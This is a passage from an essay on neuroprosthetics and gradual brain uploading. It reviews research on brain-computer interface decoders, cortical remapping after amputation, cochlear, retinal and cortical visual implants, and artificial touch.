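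Ganguly and Carmena then gave one monkey a shuffled decoder, whose reassigned weights no longer had any sensible relation to arm movements. The monkey learned to use this one too, and completed 94 per cent of trials from the third day to the eighth. In another experiment a monkey practised with an old and a new decoder, each with its own colour cue. By the fourth day it succeeded in at least 97 per cent of trials with either, and 9 of the 15 neurons had different preferred directions depending on which decoder was running.

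A newly trained decoder predicted real arm movements as well as the old one, but its weights differed slightly, and performance dropped as soon as the researchers switched to it. When they retrained the decoder every day, no stable pattern formed during the experiment.

Lebedev (2017), in a commentary on *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, raises the problem of how to measure a neuron's preferred direction when that neuron is driving the cursor. With so few neurons, part of the relation between firing and direction follows from the decoder's arithmetic, whatever the brain has learned. This is a fair concern about the maps, but it does not undermine the behavioural result, since a monkey that scores 94 per cent with a scrambled decoder has clearly learned something.

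In human users, the recorded signals shift from day to day, a complication that Ganguly and Carmena took care to avoid. Natraj, Seko and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible regulation of representations on a drifting manifold*, examined this drift in the man who later controlled the robotic arm. He had 128 electrodes on the surface of his brain and imagined moving his thumb, head, feet and other body parts. The brain activity for each imagined movement can be pictured as a point on a map. The points shifted together from day to day, but the distances between them stayed nearly the same, so a decoder that allowed for the shift could keep working.

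His brain activity also changed as he learned to use the interface. The team assigned imagined movements to directions of the arm, so that imagining a head movement moved the arm one way and imagining a foot movement moved it back. With seven movements to choose from, guessing would be right 14 per cent of the time. A decoder identified the movement correctly in 68 per cent of trials when he had no feedback, and in 80 per cent when he could watch its choices on a screen. After the team updated the decoder with data from those trials, the figure rose to 86 per cent. Accuracy improved mainly because his brain activity varied less from one attempt to the next when he had feedback. The patterns for different movements also grew more distinct over the days as he practised with the interface, but they changed little when he imagined the same movements without it.

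This kind of learning does not always happen. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* describes a woman whose decoder confused certain fingers. Although she had some idea which ones, her brain activity for those fingers did not become easier to tell apart over several weeks. She received feedback only after each attempt, which may explain why.

*Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes a person with ALS who used six spoken commands for three months without recalibration. UCSF's claim that such devices had worked for only a day or two without adjustment before its arm study is therefore too strong. However, choosing among six commands is much easier than steering an arm. UCSF's system later needed a 15-minute "tune-up" when the man in the arm study returned to it after some months.

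In the speech system, the decoder does most of the adapting. It retrains in the background as the man talks, using new sentences from the same day along with older ones. It sets aside about a third of the new sentences for testing and keeps an update only if the updated version does better on them. It helped that the signals changed little. On a scale where 1 means identical, the pattern of speech activity across most of the grids still scored above 0.6 after 18 months.

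One likely reason constant retraining helped this man but hurt the monkeys is scale. The monkeys' decoders depended on 10 or 15 neurons, so a small change in the weights could undo what the animal had learned. The speech decoder draws on 256 electrodes and months of examples. The man was also trying to speak, which he had done all his life, and the decoder had to learn what those attempts looked like in his brain.

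The most impressive human results are therefore weaker evidence for the brain's ability to adapt than they first appear. Much of the success came from decoders that learned to fit a particular brain. This is convenient for the first stage of uploading because it means less work for the patient, but training the decoder requires knowing what the patient meant. The speech decoder can be trained on sentences that the user has confirmed, and an arm decoder can be trained on the assumption that he was aiming at the target.

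### Patterns that are easy or hard to learn

The monkeys learned to use a shuffled decoder, but other experiments found that learning time differs sharply between decoders. The time depends on the neural manifold, the limited set of activity patterns that a group of connected neurons normally produces.

Two neurons that share most of their inputs might each fire at about 20 spikes a second, with rates that rise and fall together. Their usual patterns are (10, 10), (20, 20) and (30, 30). A decoder that uses their sum, *v* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ − 40, gives −20, 0 and +20, so the user can move the cursor in either direction right away. A decoder that uses their difference, *v* = *r*₁ − *r*₂, gives 0 every time. To move the cursor right, the user would need a pattern such as (30, 10), which the shared inputs do not produce.

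Real neurons are less perfectly matched. Suppose that each rate varies with a standard deviation σ of 5 spikes a second and that the correlation ρ between them is 0.8. Then

variance of *r*₁ + *r*₂ = 2σ²(1 + ρ) = 90

variance of *r*₁ − *r*₂ = 2σ²(1 − ρ) = 10

The standard deviation is about 9.5 for the sum and 3.2 for the difference. If the cursor moves only when the decoder's output is at least 15 above its average, and the rates follow a normal distribution, the sum will reach that threshold by chance about 6 per cent of the time and the difference about once in a million. A learner who improves by repeating whatever worked will therefore have many early successes with the sum and almost none with the difference.

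With many neurons, the manifold has more dimensions. Researchers describe the activity as *r* = *μ* + *Λz*, plus noise, where *μ* is the list of average rates, *z* is a short list of shared signals, and *Λ* is a table of how strongly each neuron follows each shared signal. A linear decoder *W* applied to *r* − *μ* produces *WΛz*, plus noise. If *WΛ* is zero for some direction of the cursor, no normal pattern will move the cursor that way.

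Sadtler and colleagues tested this in monkeys in *Neural Constraints on Learning* (2014), the starting point for *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*. They recorded dozens of neurons while a monkey used an intuitive decoder to move a cursor, and found that about ten shared signals captured most of the coordinated activity. They then changed the decoder. In some sessions, the new decoder still responded to the monkey's usual patterns but paired them with different cursor movements. In others, it needed combinations that the neurons seldom produced. The monkeys learned to use their old patterns in new ways within hours, but made little progress in the same time when they needed new patterns. A later review, *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties*, concludes that the manifold seems to determine which motor skills are easy or difficult to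 learn.

Golub and colleagues (2018), in *Learning by Neural Reassociation*, studied what changed in the neurons during the quick learning. The monkeys kept much the same set of patterns but assigned them to different movements. In the two-neuron case, this is like learning a decoder with its sign reversed, *v* = 40 − *r*₁ − *r*₂. To go right, the monkey now produces (10, 10), a pattern it already had, instead of (30, 30).

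Oby and colleagues (2019), in *New Neural Activity Patterns Emerge with Long-Term Learning*, gave monkeys several days to practise with decoders that required unfamiliar combinations. The monkeys learned, and patterns outside the original manifold appeared as they improved. Learning the shuffled decoder in the earlier work also took days. Animals adapt faster to smaller changes. According to *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, they can compensate within tens to hundreds of trials when researchers rotate a decoder so that the cursor veers off course.

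The limits may be less firm than they appear. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* points out that most experiments use very simple tasks, which could make neural activity look simple too. A monkey that moves a cursor to eight targets may have many other activity patterns that it never needed in the laboratory. A decoder that counts as unfamiliar in an experiment may therefore be less foreign to the brain than the experiment suggests.

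It makes sense for a patient to begin with decoders that use existing patterns. These suit a new arm that moves like the old one, but are less helpful for an artificial body with extra joints or limbs, which may need commands the motor cortex has never sent. The experiments suggest that people could learn some of these commands with practice, but the tasks involved cursors, and nobody has established how much longer it would take to learn to control a whole body.

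### The dispute over cortical reorganisation

The changes described so far happen within a group of neurons that continues to control movement. Cortical reorganisation is the stronger claim that a brain area takes on a different function after losing its usual input or output. If this happened on a large scale, it could make gradual uploading harder, because the area that once controlled a lost hand might no longer be available to control a new one. It could also help, because healthy tissue might take over the work of regions that a surgeon removed.

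The classic evidence came from monkeys. The surface of the brain contains a map of touch in which neighbouring patches mostly serve neighbouring parts of the body, although the patch for the hand lies next to the one for the face. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* recounts how Michael Merzenich's group amputated a single finger and found that the areas for the adjacent fingers expanded a little. This led to a rule that such changes could extend no more than about 2 millimetres. Tim Pons and colleagues later studied monkeys that had lost all sensation from one arm years earlier. Touching the face activated the whole former arm area, a strip 10 to 14 millimetres long.

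*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) disputes the usual reading of these experiments. Much of its argument concerns how researchers draw the maps, commonly by assigning each patch of cortex to whichever body part produces the strongest response there. Suppose a patch responds to the hand with a strength of 10 and to the face with a strength of 1. After the hand is amputated, the face produces the strongest remaining response, so the map shows the face taking over the patch, even though the patch responds to the face exactly as it did before. Makin and Krakauer accept that weak existing connections can grow stronger, but they deny that an area begins to perform an unrelated kind of processing.

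The monkey data are compatible with this view. *Brain (re)organisation following amputation* notes that face responses in the former hand area are considerably smaller than those in the face area. It also argues that much of the change comes from unmasking, in which inputs that were always present become detectable once the stronger ones have gone.

Most human studies had compared amputees with other people, so they had no record of what any one person's map had looked like before the amputation. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by studying three adults who were about to lose an arm. They scanned each person twice before the operation and several times afterwards, for up to five years in one case. In the scanner, the participants tapped their fingers and pursed their lips. After the amputation, they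 did the same with the fingers of the phantom hand. Muscles in the remaining part of the arm contracted when they did this, which showed that they were really trying to move.

The hand area looked much the same before and after amputation, in both touch and motor cortex, and the lip area did not spread into it. Schone and colleagues trained a program on the earlier scans to recognise which finger a person was moving, then tested it on the phantom fingers. It was right about 90 per cent of the time for one participant after 18 months and for another after six months. For the third, who had poor control of the hand even before losing it, the program was right 67 per cent of the time after five years, still better than chance. A comparison group of 26 people, who had lost an arm 23.5 years earlier on average, had similar maps.

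Some evidence still suggests that the cortex changes after amputation. In *Hand-to-Face Remapping But No Differences in Temporal Discrimination*, researchers brushed the faces of arm amputees with a cotton bud, and 42.1 per cent also felt it in the missing hand, which the researchers took as a sign of reorganisation in touch cortex. But the test measures what people feel, and unmasked connections could produce the same feeling without any change in what the hand area does. Schone and colleagues mention the view that an area can keep its old map while acquiring some new responses. They also acknowledge that remapping occurs in children.

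Three people are a small sample, and a brain scan averages over many neurons, so fine changes could have been missed. A few of the analyses showed slightly weaker distinctions between fingers. Still, scanning the same people before and after is a much better test than comparing different people, and the results make a wholesale takeover of the adult hand area unlikely.

That is encouraging for the replacement of limbs. Someone who lost an arm decades ago probably still has a hand area that a decoder could read, and *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* found that the brain's representation of the fingers persisted in a person who could no longer move them. But the same evidence counts against any plan that relies on the remaining brain to take over whatever a device fails to do. Adults can strengthen and retrain what is already there, but they do not seem to have spare regions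 that can take on any task.

### Rerouted nerves and an extra thumb

Surgery on nerves and tendons is a different test, because it changes what a motor command does without operating on the brain. In a nerve transfer, a surgeon connects a working nerve to a paralysed muscle. For example, nerves that normally drive the breathing muscles between the ribs can be connected to the biceps. The fibres take months to grow into the muscle, and patients then bend the elbow at first by taking a breath or straining. With training, many learn to bend it without thinking about their breathing. They have learned a new link between an intention and a muscle, and their breathing muscles still work.

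A tendon transfer redirects the pull of a working muscle. *Cortical Plasticity After Surgical Tendon Transfer in Tetraplegics* followed people with paralysed hands whose surgeons had attached an elbow-bending muscle to the hand so that it produced a grip. Over the months they spent learning to use it, the brain activity associated with that muscle moved from the elbow area towards the hand area. The study presents this as a sign that the cortex can rearrange itself, but stresses that it had few patients. Somebody who wants to grip will use the part of the cortex that has always controlled gripping, so the shift may only mean that the connections from there to the rerouted muscle became stronger.

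Kieliba and colleagues (2021), in *Robotic Hand Augmentation Drives Changes in Neural Body Representation*, fitted volunteers with an extra robotic thumb on the little-finger side of the hand, which they controlled by pressing with their toes. After five days of practice, the volunteers could build towers of blocks one-handed or hold several objects at once, and they could use the thumb while doing arithmetic. Brain scans showed that activity for the natural fingers of that hand had become slightly less distinct, although the overall layout of the hand area remained.

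In all three cases, people learned control that they had never had, and the changes in their brains were small compared with what they could now do. Wearers controlled the extra thumb with toe movements they could already make, so someone pressing with the toes to hold a cup could not use the same toes freely to walk. A patient with an artificial body would face this trade-off wherever a new function shared its commands with an old one.

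### What a patient would have to relearn

How much a patient must relearn depends largely on how closely the new command resembles an old one. A patient who only has to attempt a familiar movement can start almost at once. The typing system needed as few as 30 sentences for calibration. For the man with ALS, a better decoder cut the daily wait for a working cursor from an average of two minutes to less than one, although he still spent about nine minutes a day on calibration in total.

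Skill takes longer to build than basic control. The faster typist began at 34 characters a minute and averaged 91 in the last session that Hashimoto and colleagues analysed, some weeks later. The decoder's error rate hardly changed, so most of the gain came from him. As he sped up, his brain activity for the different finger movements became more alike and, in offline tests, harder to tell apart. The robotic arm user's patterns had instead become more distinct with practice. This may be because the man with the arm was sending separate commands, while the typist was running movements together in sequence. If so, practising for fluency could sometimes make movements harder to decode.

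Unfamiliar commands need longer training. The man with the robotic arm spent two weeks imagining simple movements before he tried to use the arm. His control was still poor, so he practised on a virtual arm that showed him how accurate each attempt was. After that he needed only a few sessions to transfer the skill to the real one.

People sometimes learn by finding an easier way to do the same thing. The man with ALS began by trying to speak aloud. Without being told which method to use, he later switched to mouthing words silently, which tired him less, and his speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50. In prompted tests, accuracy was 96.5 per cent for silent speech, compared with more than 99 per cent for attempts to speak aloud. If the decoder had accepted only his original method, he would have remained slower.

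The patient might also have to relearn motor control more than once. The decoder for an artificial arm is trained on signals from a particular motor cortex. If a surgeon later replaced that cortex, the new part would have to send the same signals in the same places. Otherwise, the patient and the decoder would have to adapt to each other again, without the tissue that seems to help with learning new skills.

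Even though he is well practised, the man with ALS speaks at about a third of the usual conversational rate. Words take about a fifth of a second to decode as he speaks, and the final version of a sentence usually appears nearly two seconds after he finishes it. His carers spend about 20 minutes each day connecting the equipment. Tiredness makes the decoding less accurate. Users of brain–computer interfaces also often perform worse when they try to do something else at the same time.

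## Replacing the senses with implants

Most users of a robotic arm guide it by watching it, so an artificial body would be of little use to someone who couldn't see, hear and feel through it. Every sensory implant needs an encoder, an algorithm that converts sensor data, such as sound from a microphone, into stimulation of nerves or brain tissue. Encoders are harder to check than decoders because engineers can compare a decoder's output with the sentence the user meant, but only the user knows what an encoder's signals sound or feel like.

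Information from a natural sense passes through several layers of cells on its way to the cortex. An implant sends its signal into one of these layers, replaces the earlier ones, and relies on living tissue for the rest. The later the signal enters, the more natural processing the implant's encoder has to reproduce.

### Hearing through a cochlear implant

In a healthy ear, sound vibrates the cochlea, a coiled tube filled with fluid. High frequencies shake the part near the entrance most, and low frequencies shake the part near the tip most. Hair cells along the tube convert the movement into signals for the auditory nerve, so the brain can tell the frequency of a sound partly from which nerve cells fire. A cochlear implant bypasses the eardrum, the middle-ear bones and the hair cells, and stimulates the nerve cells directly through a strip of electrodes that a surgeon threads into the cochlea.

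The encoder usually runs in a processor behind the ear. It splits the sound into frequency bands, roughly one per electrode, and tracks the envelope of each band, meaning its loudness from moment to moment. It discards most of the finer structure of the sound wave. For band *k*, the current at time *t* is

*I*ₖ(*t*) = *g*ₖ(*E*ₖ(*t*))

Here *E*ₖ is the envelope, and *g*ₖ compresses it into the range between the weakest current the patient can hear on that electrode and the strongest that is still comfortable. An audiologist sets these limits for each patient. The lowest frequency bands go to the deepest electrodes and the highest to those near the entrance of the cochlea. According to *Imaging-based frequency mapping for cochlear implants*, clinics commonly assign the bands from a default table that doesn't account for where the electrodes sit in each patient's cochlea.

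Cochlear implants convey rhythm much better than pitch because so few electrodes serve the whole auditory nerve. *Abnormal Pitch Perception Produced by Cochlear Implant Stimulation* reports that the smallest pitch difference users can detect, relative to the starting pitch, is at best 24 times as large as in natural hearing. If a person could just distinguish 1,000 Hz from 1,010 Hz with natural hearing, the second tone would have to be about 1,240 Hz for them to hear a difference through the implant.

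People who lost their hearing after learning to speak make their largest gains in understanding speech during the first months with an implant, and smaller gains later. Some of the early improvement may come from changes outside the brain. *Longitudinal Correlation of Frequency-to-Place Mismatch and Postoperative Speech Perception Outcomes* notes that electrical resistance at the electrodes falls within three to six months and patients become comfortable with stronger stimulation. This widens the range of loudness the implant can convey, and patients with a wider range tend to recognise speech better.

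### Voices that stay too high

Many electrode strips do not reach the deepest part of the cochlea, where the nerve cells for the lowest frequencies lie. The encoder then has to send low sounds to cells that normally carry higher ones. Dorman, Natale and colleagues (2022), in *Upward Shifts in the Internal Representation of Frequency Can Persist*, studied five women with strips 18.5 millimetres long. On average, the deepest electrode lay beside nerve cells that naturally respond to 718 Hz. If the encoder sends a 250 Hz sound there, the mismatch is

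log₂(718 ÷ 250) ≈ 1.5 octaves

All five women were deaf in one ear and heard normally with the other, so they could directly compare what they heard in each ear. The researchers played a sentence in a man's voice through the implant, then played it to the good ear and altered it until the woman said the two versions sounded very close. They could raise the voice's pitch or shift its formants, the resonances that depend on the size of the speaker's mouth and throat. Raising the formants makes a speaker sound smaller. The researchers repeated the test after the women had used their implants for at least another year.

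| Participant | Months of use at each test | Formant shift needed (Hz) | Voice pitch shift needed (Hz) | Chose "normal" as a description at the second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7, then 39 | +150, then +100 | +80, then +80 | Yes |
| 2 | 3, then 17 | +100, then +140 | +10, then +10 | Yes |
| 3 | 6, then 30 | +320, then +320 | +10, then +10 | Yes |
| 4 | 10, then 41 | 0, then +500 | 0, then +50 | No |
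| 5 | 20, then 47 | +80, then 0 | +30, then +30 | Yes |

Only participant 5's formants returned to normal, and nobody's voice pitch came down, but the women's descriptions changed a great deal. Recalling the first days, four chose "chipmunk-like" from a list of terms, and several chose "metallic" or "distorted". By the second test, four chose "normal", among other words. Participant 1 also chose "clear" and "rich", although her match still needed a voice pitch 80 Hz too high, so she had apparently come to accept a sound that was still wrong. The women described the early sound years later, so memory may have exaggerated the contrast, but the matches did not depend on memory.

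The women wore their implants for an average of 11.5 hours a day, so lack of use is an unlikely explanation. But each could hear natural voices through her other ear, and someone deaf in both ears might adapt differently. *Abnormal Pitch Perception Produced by Cochlear Implant Stimulation* cites work by Reiss and colleagues in which the pitch heard from an electrode changed over the first few years, sometimes by as much as two octaves. *Benefits to Speech Perception in Noise From the Binaural Integration* describes another group of five people, deaf in one ear, who showed no statistically significant change after 12 months. That group had longer electrode strips, so there may have been little mismatch to correct. The studies also measured different things, and a single electrode's pitch could drift while speech as a whole still sounded high.

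Speech understanding recovers better than sound quality. In *Longitudinal Correlation of Frequency-to-Place Mismatch and Postoperative Speech Perception Outcomes*, patients with a larger frequency mismatch tended to recognise speech less well, and the link was strongest three months after activation. Listeners have always had to recognise the same word from speakers with very different voices, which Dorman and colleagues call normalisation. This experience may help them understand speech through an implant even when it makes the speaker sound like a smaller person.

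Some patients do not adapt, and for them it is better to change the encoder. *Matching the pitch perception of the cochlear implanted ear* describes a woman who soon understood speech well but for two years could not get used to the implant's tone. When her clinicians reassigned the frequency bands to match the pitch in her other ear, she found the sound much more acceptable. Two others in the same study noticed almost no change.

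### People deaf from birth

Adults who have been deaf since birth usually gain much less from an implant than people who lost their hearing later. Many learn to detect sounds but cannot understand speech without lip-reading. The usual explanation is a critical period, a stretch of early life in which a sense needs input for its brain circuits to develop normally. During those years, activity strengthens some connections and removes others. Without sound, the auditory cortex does not develop the connections that distinguish one speech sound from another, so it is poorly equipped to interpret signals from an implant fitted decades later.

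Sharma, Dorman and Spahr (2002), in *A sensitive period for the development of the central auditory system in children with cochlear implants*, studied 104 children deaf from birth. They timed the first large wave of brain activity after a sound, which arrives sooner as the auditory system matures. Children who received implants by about age three and a half had normal timing for their age within six months. Few of those who received implants after age seven caught up. The boundary is gradual, as some children who received implants between those ages did well.

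Even when a child receives a cochlear implant early, the brain apparently cannot recover pitch information that the encoder discards. Deroche, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Deficits in the pitch sensitivity of cochlear-implanted children speaking English or Mandarin*, found that school-aged children with implants were poor at detecting pitch differences. These included Mandarin speakers, who have a strong reason to learn the skill because their language uses pitch to tell words apart.

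A hearing adult who chose gradual uploading would already have a developed auditory cortex, like the implant recipients who do well. Critical periods would be a much bigger obstacle for someone who wanted a sense they had never had.

### Sight through the retina

In the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye, photoreceptors convert light into electrical signals. Bipolar cells process these signals and pass them to ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Geographic atrophy, an advanced form of age-related macular degeneration, kills the photoreceptors in the centre of the retina. Most of the cells behind them survive, as *Simultaneous perception of prosthetic and natural vision in AMD patients* explains. An implant can therefore replace the photoreceptors and leave the rest of the pathway intact.

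PRIMA, from the California company Science Corporation, does this with a chip 2 millimetres square and about half as thick as a photoreceptor is long. *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and a pocket computer adjusts the contrast and magnification. The glasses project the picture onto the chip in near-infrared light 30 times a second. Each of the chip's 378 pixels converts the light into a pulse of current that stimulates nearby bipolar cells, and longer pulses look brighter.

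The chip needs projected light because daylight is far too weak to power it, according to *Simulation of prosthetic vision with the PRIMA system*. The projected light is near-infrared, which the surviving photoreceptors around the chip cannot detect, so users keep their natural side vision and see both images at once. An earlier implant, Argus II, sat on the other side of the retina and also stimulated fibres passing through from elsewhere, which distorted the picture. PRIMA's pixels stimulate the cells next to them, so a spot of light on the chip appears in about the right place.

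Holz and colleagues tested PRIMA in 38 people, with an average age of 79, at 17 hospitals in five European countries. The trial had no comparison group, and each participant's vision with the device was compared with the same eye's vision before surgery. Science Corporation designed the trial and analysed the data.

The trial measured sharpness of vision in logMAR, the logarithm of the smallest detail a person can make out, in minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree). Normal vision is 0, and larger numbers are worse. One letter on the eye chart is worth 0.02. Eligible participants had a score of 1.2 or worse in the treated eye, meaning that at best it could see at 20 feet what a normal eye sees at 320 feet.

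After a year, 26 of the 32 people still available for testing had improved by at least ten letters. Another six were not tested because three had died, one had withdrawn and two could not attend. If those six are counted as not improving, the success rate was 68 per cent. The average gain with the glasses was 24.5 letters. Without the glasses, vision in the treated eye had not changed.

Much of this gain came from magnification. When the researchers turned off the zoom and projected test shapes directly, participants averaged 1.32, which is the limit the pixels impose. At that score, the finest visible detail spans

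10^1.32 ≈ 21 minutes of arc

A fourfold zoom cuts the angle each pixel covers from 21 minutes of arc to about 5. But the whole chip covers only about 7 degrees of the view without zoom and less than 2 at fourfold zoom, so users see either a few letters sharply or a larger area poorly. Ordinary magnifiers and implanted telescopes also help people with this disease, though Holz and colleagues give the typical gain from these aids as about 12 letters, half of PRIMA's.

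Doctors switch the chip on about a month after surgery, and patients then train for several months to interpret what they see, according to Moorfields BRC's *Pioneering PRIMA eye device restores reading vision to blind eyes* (2025). Sheila Irvine, a participant in London, said that "the more hours I put in, the more I pick up." At six months, 20 of 35 people had gained ten letters or more, a smaller share than at a year. The chip itself did not improve, so practice, including practice with the zoom, probably explains much of the later progress.

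By the end of the first year, 27 of the 32 could read letters, numbers or words at home. Frank Brodie, one of the trial's researchers, said in BrightFocus' *PRIMA implant brings vision restoration within reach* that patients could read again but "not fast, not quickly". Their answers to a questionnaire about daily life showed no change, although the trial was too small to rule one out.

Nineteen participants, half of the total, had 26 serious complications between them. The most common was raised pressure in the eye, which resolved in every case. Four complications were severe, including a retinal detachment. Most of the 26 occurred within two months of surgery, and nearly all of those cleared up within two months. The damaged area of the retina grew by 8.5 square millimetres in the treated eyes, compared with 2.5 in the untreated ones, which the researchers attribute to the surgery. These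 may be reasonable risks for patients who have already lost central vision, but a person with healthy eyes would give up far more vision than the PRIMA implant could provide.

Science Corp. announced on 22 July 2026 that PRIMA had received a CE mark, which allows it to be sold in 30 European countries. The company expected the first commercial operation soon in Germany. PRIMA was not on sale elsewhere.

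### Sight through the visual cortex

A retinal implant cannot help someone whose optic nerve no longer works. A cortical implant bypasses the eye, the optic nerve and the relay in the thalamus, and stimulates the visual cortex. Users see phosphenes, spots of light that appear without any light entering the eye. *Playing the electric light orchestra* collects descriptions of phosphenes that range from round white spots to a shape like "half a matchstick at arm's length", and from no colour at all to vivid or "unreal" ones. Electrodes inside the cortex can produce phosphenes with 10 to 100 times less current than electrodes on its surface.

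Three people have received the intracortical visual prosthesis developed by a team led by Philip Troyk at the Illinois Institute of Technology. Surgeons operated on the first in 2022 and the second in 2024. The third received 34 wireless stimulators with a total of 544 electrodes, which exceeds the number of pixels in PRIMA. *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* (Laws, 2026) reports that Rush University Medical Center announced this operation on 29 October 2026. *Third Successful Implantation of Wireless Visual Prosthesis Brain Implant* (Illinois Tech, 2026) states that the operation took place in May and that testing was due to begin after four weeks of recovery.

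The team compares the resulting vision to looking through the holes of a colander. Users cannot recognise faces, read or do without a cane. Illinois Tech reports that the device improved participants' ability to navigate and do simple visual tasks, but gives no figures. Troyk told Laws that none of the three had lasting medical side effects, and that surgeons had chosen exact target locations for the third implant instead of placing the stimulators at their own discretion.

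Most visual implants send fixed patterns of stimulation, although brains can respond to the same pattern very differently. UCSB Computer Science's *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant* describes a neural network encoder that adapts the stimulation to responses recorded from a blind participant's cortex. The encoder therefore does some of the adapting, as the retrained speech decoders did.

Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, plans a similar device called Blindsight, in which a camera would send signals wirelessly to electrodes in the visual cortex. *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that no person had yet received one. The US regulator had given the device a "breakthrough" designation in 2024, which speeds up review but does not mean it is safe or effective. On 4 December, *Neuralink se acerca a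 uno de los mayores sueños de Elon Musk* (Delgado, 2026) still described the first operation as coming "soon".

Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness* reports Musk's claim that Blindsight will work even for people who "have never seen". The Illinois team recruits only people who lost their sight as adults and had normal or near-normal vision for at least their first ten years. Experience with cochlear implants suggests this restriction is wise. Stimulation might well produce some sensation in a person blind from birth, but their visual cortex would have had no chance to learn what patterns of light mean.

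### Why more electrodes may not sharpen the image

Fine and Boynton (2024), in *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects*, argue that phosphenes do not work like pixels, so a thousand electrodes would not give a thousand-pixel picture. They built a computer model of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, and used it to predict what people see when an electrode stimulates this area. The predictions correlated well with the brightness, size and detection thresholds that earlier patients had reported (0.77 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect).

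Each neuron in this area responds to a small patch of the view, its receptive field. Many also respond best to edges at a particular angle. In the model, a phosphene is the sum of the receptive fields of all the neurons the current reaches. Even a very small electrode stimulates neighbouring neurons that respond best to similar angles, so the person sees a shape the size of their receptive fields, often stretched or irregular, rather than a tiny dot. Reducing the stimulated patch below half a millimetre in radius brings little benefit. The model fits informal reports from patients with tiny electrodes, who saw "amoeba" shapes about half a degree across, roughly the width of the full moon.

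Packing in more electrodes runs into the same limit. Fine and Boynton place a point *x* degrees from the centre of gaze at a distance along the cortex of

*y* = *k* log(*x* + *a*)

with *k* = 15 millimetres and *a* = 0.5 degrees in most of their simulations. The centre of gaze takes up a very large area of cortex, so it looks like the best place to crowd electrodes together. However, receptive fields there are still about σ = 0.16 + 0.08*x* degrees across. Two phosphenes overlap heavily unless their electrodes are at least this far apart:

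spacing ≈ σ × *k* ÷ (*x* + *a*)

This gives 4.8 millimetres at the centre of gaze, 1.5 millimetres at 5 degrees and 1.3 millimetres at 20 degrees. Near the centre, electrodes a millimetre apart would light up almost the same spot. Fine and Boynton found that a layout with fewer electrodes near the centre gave the clearest simulated picture, even though it had the fewest electrodes overall.

Natural vision can resolve finer detail than a single neuron's receptive field would allow because the brain reads the pattern of activity across hundreds or thousands of neurons. To create the impression of a single star, an implant would have to stimulate each of those neurons by the right amount. An electrode that drives all the cells around it cannot do this, however many electrodes the implant has. Timing also matters. In earlier experiments, people could not recognise a letter when several electrodes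 fired together, but could when the electrodes fired one after another, as if tracing its shape.

The argument applies to electrodes that stimulate whole groups of cells, and it does not rule out a better kind of device. Fine and Boynton say that resolution would improve if engineers could stimulate only the neurons with very small receptive fields. Their model uses receptive field data from monkeys and covers only one visual area. It does not include learning, so it predicts what a phosphene looks like but not how a user might interpret it after years of practice. Still, it gives a good reason to doubt forecasts of sharp sight based on electrode counts. A matched component for the eye would need to reproduce the pattern of activity across the optic nerve, and adding a few thousand phosphenes would not bring an implant much closer to doing that.

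### Restoring touch

Touch matters most when a hand is closing on something, because a person can see that a robotic finger has reached a cup but not how hard it is pressing. Engineers have restored some touch by stimulating either the nerves that once served the hand or the touch cortex. The second method, intracortical microstimulation, passes small currents through electrodes inside the cortex, bypassing the skin, nerves and spinal cord.

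Flesher and colleagues (2021), in *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control*, tested artificial touch in a man with paralysed hands. He controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex, and sensors in its fingers set the current delivered to his touch cortex, which rose as the fingers pressed harder. With touch, his median time to pick up and move an object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2, mainly because he spent less time trying to grip it. Only one person took part, but the improvement is large.

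Later work has made the sensations more precise. In *Evoking stable and precise tactile sensations via multi-electrode intracortical microstimulation*, Greenspon and colleagues (2025) found that one electrode usually produced a weak feeling in a small area of the hand, which stayed in the same place throughout the study. Stimulating through several electrodes with overlapping areas produced a stronger feeling that was easier to locate. In *Tactile edges and motion via patterned microstimulation*, Valle and colleagues (2025) stimulated through groups of electrodes in planned patterns. Participants felt edges and movement across the skin, and the researchers could control the movement's speed and direction.

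### Touch that stayed in the wrong place

When an electrode stimulates a nerve, the person feels the touch wherever the stimulated fibres used to end, and the surgeon cannot choose that place in advance. A sensor on the thumb might therefore cause a feeling in the palm. If the brain could learn from watching the hand, the feeling should gradually move towards the thumb.

In *Chronic Use of a Sensitized Bionic Hand*, Ortiz-Catalan, Mastinu and colleagues (2020) studied three men who had each lost an arm above the elbow. Surgeons had anchored an artificial arm to the bone and wrapped electrodes around the remaining nerves. Pressing the artificial thumb stimulated a nerve between 5 and 30 times a second, with harder presses producing faster stimulation. One man felt the touch on the edge of his palm below the little finger, another on the lower part of the thumb, and the third on the tip of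 the middle finger.

The three men used the hand at home for an average of 13 to 18 hours a day. Each day they received an average of 20, 59 and 45 minutes of stimulation, respectively. The researchers followed them for 28, 8 and 10 months after switching on the sensor, so at those averages each man would have felt well over 200 hours of touch in the wrong place.

The feeling did not move towards the sensor. From one test to the next it usually shifted by a millimetre or less, in no consistent direction. To check this, the researchers divided the overall shift by the total length of all the small shifts:

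vector strength = |sum of the shifts| ÷ sum of their lengths

Four shifts of 1 millimetre towards the thumb would score 1, while two towards it and two away would score 0. The men's scores were no higher than random shifts would produce. The same spots had already been stable for months before the sensor was connected.

The men still benefited from the touch. They coordinated their grip better when an object's weight changed unexpectedly, and they became better at telling pulse rates apart. One said of the arm, "I don't carry it; it is me." Evidently a person can accept a hand as his own and use touch from it while feeling that touch in the wrong place.

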